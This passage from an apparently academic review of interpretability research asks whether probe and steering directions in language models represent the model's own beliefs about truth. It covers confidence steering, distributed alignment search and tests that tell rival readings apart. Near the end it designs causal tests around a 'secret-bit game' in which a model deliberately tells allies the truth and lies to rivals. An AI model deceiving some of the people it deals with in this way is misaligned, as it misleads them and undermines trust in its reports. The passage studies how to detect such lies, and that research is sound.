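In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied a related state, a model's confidence that its own answer is correct. They measured whether the model answered or abstained, a decision that depends on that confidence. They turned SimpleQA's factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and added a fifth for declining to answer.

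For the steering experiment they used Gemma 3 27B. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and computed a margin for each:

$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here each $C$ is the probability the model gives to an option, corrected to be closer to the model's actual accuracy. The researchers averaged the activations for 25 questions with high margins, subtracted the average for 25 with low margins, and added multiples of the difference at the last token of each of 500 new prompts. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

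This is a large effect, but the method makes it less surprising. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent whether the model answers or abstains. The push also acted at the last position of the prompt, a position Marks and Tegmark avoided because steering there might only overwrite the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the effect into parts. They attribute 67% of it to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when $m$ was negative, and any push that changed its decision had to change the sign of $m$. The analysis therefore can't show that a separate estimate of confidence changed first and then altered the decision.

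The unsteered experiments gave results closer to what one would expect of a belief. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers before giving it the option to abstain. Once it had that option, each extra 0.1 of confidence made abstention about 12 percentage points less likely. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question did. They then told the model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold. Abstention depended about equally on the threshold and on the confidence measured earlier.

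A belief should combine with instructions in this way, so that the same belief leads to different actions under different rules. But these results are correlations. Kumaran and colleagues steered confidence and varied the threshold in separate experiments. Doing both in one experiment would be a stronger test.

A belief that one's answer is right must also track whether it is right. In Gemma, the adjusted probability of the chosen answer separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62, and linear probes on the activations reached 0.59. Steering also suggested weak tracking. The model answered 33.5% of questions under the strongest push away from confidence and 93% under the strongest push towards it, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering didn't change which option the model preferred, it would have got about 51% of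 the additional questions right when it was declining them, nearly as high a share as for the questions it was answering.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from the signal that tracks its accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to rate their answers in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse at identifying correct answers than the models' probabilities, yet they helped predict abstention even after accounting for those probabilities. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that stated confidence and the signal for accuracy lie along perpendicular directions. Steering along the stated-confidence direction could make a model sound more certain, and perhaps act that way, without affecting its information about whether it is right.

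### Whose belief a representation holds

None of these tests shows that a represented belief is the model's own rather than that of someone in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had asked for evidence on this point. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied it in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using prompts like "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what color Anna believes the cup is and "red" when asked what color it really is.

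Steele and colleagues found a set of directions that carried the colour in Anna's belief, then exchanged the activations' components along those directions while the model answered a question about reality. The exchange moved the answer 95% of the way to the other colour in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, compared with about 3% for a control exchange. The directions therefore held a colour but didn't mark whether it belonged to Anna's belief or to the world, although one might expect the model to store the two colours in separate places. A separate mechanism selected the right colour according to the question.

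These experiments concern colours stated in a prompt, and it isn't clear whether general knowledge works the same way. If it does, a direction could pass a demanding causal test without being specific to what the model itself accepts. An experimenter could find a direction by studying what Anna thinks, and intervening on it would still change the model's answer about reality just as a change of belief would.

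## Directions that steer answers without tracking truth

Passing a causal test doesn't rule out the salient-feature objection, because a feature other than truth can be both prominent in the activations and used by the model. Salience is how much the activations vary along a direction, and causal effect is how later layers respond to that variation.

A causal test may catch only some of the probes that detect Farquhar and colleagues' distractors instead of truth. A final "Banana" or "Shed" is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so steering along the direction for that word should not change the model's answer, and the test would show that the probe doesn't track truth. But if the model tends to repeat what the expert Alice says, steering along the direction for her opinion will change its answer, so a probe that tracks her opinion would pass.

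A direction for Alice's opinion could even do better in a steering test than one for the model's own judgement. Let $t$ be the model's judgement of a statement and $m$ be Alice's, each +1 for true and −1 for false. Suppose the model says TRUE whenever this score is positive:

$$s = t + 3m$$

If Alice and the model both judge a statement false, the score is −4. Reversing only Alice's opinion raises the score to +2, so the model outputs TRUE. Reversing only the model's own judgement raises the score to −2, so the model still outputs FALSE, even though it uses both Alice's opinion and its own judgement.

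Salience can also make the test easier to pass. Steering with a difference in means shifts the activation by the full gap between the two groups' averages. This gap is usually wider for a more salient feature, so the shift is larger and has more effect than the shift for a less salient feature, provided the later layers are equally sensitive to both.

### Choosing directions by their effect

The problem is clearest with distributed alignment search (DAS), which selects directions only by their effect on the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Cho and colleagues used it to search for the smallest subspace that reverses predicted correctness.

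DAS builds on activation patching. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates activation patching with a program that adds three numbers in two steps. Given 1, 3 and 5, the program first computes 1 + 3 = 4. Given 4, 5 and 6, it first computes 4 + 5 = 9. Replacing the 4 in the first run with that 9 changes the final output to 9 + 5 = 14. If part of a neural network given the same inputs stores the first sum, copying that part's values from the second run into the first should also produce 14.

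A network may spread the first sum over many numbers in the activation, so DAS searches for a subspace, which consists of all combinations of a few directions:

1. Choose pairs of inputs, a base and a source. For each pair, decide what the model should output for the base if it had the source's value of the feature.
2. Start with $k$ arbitrary directions at right angles to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix $U$.
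3. Run the model on both inputs, and replace the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the source activation:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + UU^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

4. Compare the model's output with the desired one, and adjust $U$ to bring them closer. The model itself doesn't change.
5. Score the final subspace by the share of swaps that give the desired output.

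Distributed alignment search (DAS) always trains for a change in the model's output. For example, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) looks for a subspace that shifts a model's preference from "Madrid" to "Paris" when its contents are replaced with those from a suitable second prompt. The search only has to find a subspace that produces the target answers, and the researcher supplies the name of the feature.

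*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesised computation. A result from Geiger and colleagues shows why that can mislead. They studied a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word, "taxi", entails the second, "car", and every swap had the predicted effect.

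Geiger and colleagues then found that this subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Swapping these parts gave the predicted output 97% to 98% of the time. The subspace stored "taxi" and "car", and BERT could compute their relation later, so swapping both words changed the relation too. Similarly, swapping a subspace that stored "Chicago" and "Canada" could change a verdict from TRUE to FALSE even if the subspace didn't represent truth.

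The same check gave a different result for a small network that compared pairs of objects. Its subspace for "the first two objects are equal" couldn't be split into the objects' identities, so the network seemed to represent equality itself. A second causal test can therefore distinguish between two interpretations that are both consistent with the first test's result.

A flexible search can also find an effect that plays no part in the model's normal processing. Take an activation with two numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but the later layers would say TRUE if it rose to 1. Swapping either number alone between a true and a false statement does nothing. But swapping along the diagonal, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives

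$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + u\,u^\top \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the model says TRUE. The diagonal takes information from a number the model ignores and uses it to activate a pathway that is normally idle.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which had no algorithm to find. DAS couldn't produce the desired outputs in small networks, but it increasingly could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

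Researchers use several safeguards when testing whether a model uses a subspace. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a warning that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. It therefore uses only linear subspaces, counts only the effect beyond what a cruder swap achieves, and includes random subspaces as a further control. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a penalty that keeps the altered activations closer to ones the network normally has. These precautions make it more likely that the model uses the subspace, but they don't show what the subspace represents.

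### A subspace for "arithmetic truth"

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied DAS to three instruction-tuned language models that had to verify arithmetic, such as whether 327 + 471 = 798. It found an "arithmetic truth" subspace that passed a causal test by steering wrong predictions towards correct ones, but didn't track truth.

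The study then fitted two probes and tested them on new examples. The probe for whether the arithmetic was correct did no better than chance, while the probe for the model's own prediction was always right. The study concludes that the subspace encodes a bias towards one prediction and does not encode truth.

Such a subspace can correct mistakes because, when there are only two possible verdicts, reversing a wrong one always makes it right. The same reversal would make every correct verdict wrong, so steering from wrong to right is weak evidence for a truth direction unless someone also checks that the intervention leaves correct verdicts alone when it should.

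If the models had been right 80% of the time, a truth probe could have scored about 80% just by detecting the models' verdict. The truth probe's chance score suggests that verdict and truth were nearly unrelated in these examples, which a test needs to tell them apart. The perfect score for predicting the verdict is impressive only if the models gave both verdicts reasonably often, since any probe can predict a verdict that never changes.

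These results distinguish the model's verdict from the facts, but not from the model's belief. A model that is bad at arithmetic may believe that 327 + 471 = 788. Its belief would then match its verdict rather than the facts, so a perfect belief probe would produce the same two scores.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they did better by bypassing the subspace. This also counts against the belief reading, because if the subspace held the models' belief about the equation, better reasoning should change its contents and the verdict should follow from them. The subspace seems more likely to hold a quick default verdict that the models rely on when they don't reason.

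The chance score applies only to this subspace, not to everything the models represent. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes could recover both a model's answer to three-digit additions and the true sum. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found something similar for questions with two options. At certain layers, one direction encoded the probability of the correct option and another that of the option the model chose. The model made errors when the two were misaligned. A model can therefore hold information about the right answer while choosing a different one, and a search for directions that change the output may well find the direction for the chosen answer first.

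### Recalling something and getting it right

A direction might also reflect how the model arrived at an answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned about the subject, and are a much weaker indicator of whether the answer is true.

One study gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly continue with "Chicago" because its training data often mention Obama and Chicago together. It may also wrongly guess "Portland" as the birthplace of an obscure person it has learned nothing about. Only the first error comes from a learned association with the subject.

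To sort the errors, they stopped the model from passing information from the subject's name to later tokens, and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated, and otherwise as unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error:

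| What the detector used | LLaMA, associated errors | LLaMA, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

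The figures are AUROCs. An ordinary test could easily hide the weakness in the first column, because 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated. A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated errors would score 0.89 on all the errors together.

Recall also had a causal role. When Cheang and colleagues corrupted the activations at the subject's name or the last token, the model's predictions changed in much the same way for associated errors as for correct answers. The model depends on recall for both, so an intervention that shows recall matters can't show that an answer is true.

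Training the model to decline questions gave a similar result. After learning to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Even when trained directly on questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

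Some of the similarity comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors by how much they depended on the subject's name, so, as they acknowledge, it is unsurprising that information flowed from the name in those cases. The tests that corrupted activations are more independent of this sorting. The best detector's AUROC of 0.69 is also consistent with some information about correctness being present.

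It is less clear how far the result applies to truth probes. These detectors read the model's state just before it answered, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes read a finished statement. A model might produce "Chicago" by association and still represent "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" as false when it reads the whole sentence. If it instead represents the sentence as true, a belief probe should label it true. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using probes to detect factual errors than against using them to find beliefs.

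Marks and Tegmark had considered a related feature, "close association". "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not a sentence says that Beijing is in China. Close association usually agrees with truth on affirmative statements about cities and usually disagrees with it on negated ones. This is partly why they included negated statements in the data used to find truth directions.

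### What each reading predicts

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Interpreting a truth direction likewise requires tests for which the hypotheses about it predict different results.

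Suppose a direction separates simple true statements from false ones, and steering a model along it towards "true" changes the model's answer from FALSE to TRUE. The direction could represent any of the five features in the table below. Any of them would produce these results if the model uses that feature to judge familiar statements. The five interpretations differ in what they predict for less familiar cases and for how steering affects other sentences.

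| What the direction represents | Steering where the feature and truth come apart | Effect on other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Truth as the model sees it | If the model is lying about a false statement, its TRUE becomes FALSE | Conclusions change according to how they follow from the statement |
| The answer the model is about to give | If the model is lying about a false statement, its TRUE stays TRUE | None, or the same shift towards TRUE in all of them |
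| How probable the text is | For negated statements after negated examples, the answer moves towards FALSE | Changes that don't depend on what follows from what |
| What most people believe | For a misconception, what the model says people think changes, but not what it says is true | Changes in other opinions that people would base on this one |
| What a character in the prompt believes | For a character's mistake, what the model says the character thinks changes, but not what it says is true | Changes in the character's other beliefs and likely actions |

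The probable-text row matters because a direction that tracks probable text did steer LLaMA-2-13B in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. The row's prediction assumes that the model answers based on plausibility and has learned from the negated examples to answer TRUE when the text is improbable.

No single test in this list separates all five readings. For example, a test in which the model lies can distinguish the answer the model is about to give from the other four readings, but it can't distinguish those four from one another. A model that judges truth by plausibility or popular opinion would lie by reversing that judgement, so changing the judgement would reverse the lie, just as changing a belief would.

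| Test | Readings it separates | Readings it leaves together |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on familiar statements | None of the five, though it excludes features the model ignores | All five |
| Steering while the model lies | The coming answer from the rest | The model's view, probable text, popular belief, a character's belief |
| Steering on negated statements after negated examples | Probable text from the rest | The model's view, the coming answer, popular belief, a character's belief |
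| Asking what is true and what people think, about misconceptions the model rejects | Popular belief from the model's view | The model's view and that of a well-informed character |
| Asking what is true and what a mistaken character thinks | The character's belief from the model's view, if the model stores them separately | The model's view and popular belief, where most people are right |
| Changing a premise and reading its conclusions | The coming answer and probable text from the rest | The model's view, popular belief, a character's belief |
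| None of the above | | The model's view and the belief of a well-informed author who always agrees with it; truth and "true and easy to verify" |

The condition in the mistaken-character row is hard to meet because the directions that Steele and colleagues found encoded a colour, but not whether it was the colour Anna believed or the actual one. The test would also have to cover the mechanism that selects between Anna's belief and reality.

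The premise test has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't distinguish truth from a character's beliefs or popular opinions. These have consequences too, so a direction that represented either of them would fit the opposite movements that Schouten and colleagues found in supported and contradicted hypotheses. The movements are hard to explain if the direction represented only the coming answer or probable text.

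No amount of steering on these data could separate the pairs in the last row. If an imagined author agrees with the model about every statement, the two readings predict the same effects. This is a version of the critics' worry about knowledge that belongs to someone other than the model. Separating "true" from "true and easy to verify" would require true statements that are hard to verify, and an experimenter would have trouble knowing they were true.

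### Swaps between honest answers and lies

Causal tests are much more informative on inputs where the rival interpretations imply different results. Inputs the model gets wrong meet this condition, since its answer differs from the facts, but they can mislead. If a model represents the truth and still answers incorrectly, its representation of the truth had little control over that answer. Copying that representation into another prompt may then have no effect either, and the test would wrongly count against it.

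Deliberate lies are more useful because they depend on the truth. Such a test could use Jayabahu's secret-bit game, in which the model tells allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. In the base prompt, an ally asks for a bit that is 0, so the model answers 0. The test then copies the contents of a subspace into this prompt from each of two others in which a rival asks. In the first, the bit is 1 and the model answers 0. In the second, the bit is 0 and the model answers 1.

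| What the subspace holds | Answer to the ally after copying from the first rival prompt | Answer to the ally after copying from the second rival prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The secret bit | 1 | 0 |
| The answer the model is about to give | 0 | 1 |
| Who is asking | 1 | 1 |
| The secret bit and who is asking | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing the model uses | 0 | 0 |

The swaps give 1 and then 0 only if the subspace holds the secret bit separately from the speaker and the coming answer. Both results are the opposite of what the model said in the prompt that supplied the activation, so the swap can't have worked by copying an answer. Swaps between two ally prompts couldn't show this, because the secret bit and the answer match in ally prompts. The same match misled probes fitted on ally trials alone.

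The pattern would still show only that the subspace holds the bit as stated in the prompt. A test closer to belief would use the version of the game in which the model must infer the bit from two queues. It would also use an instructed model that lies to rivals reliably enough for its answers to follow the table.
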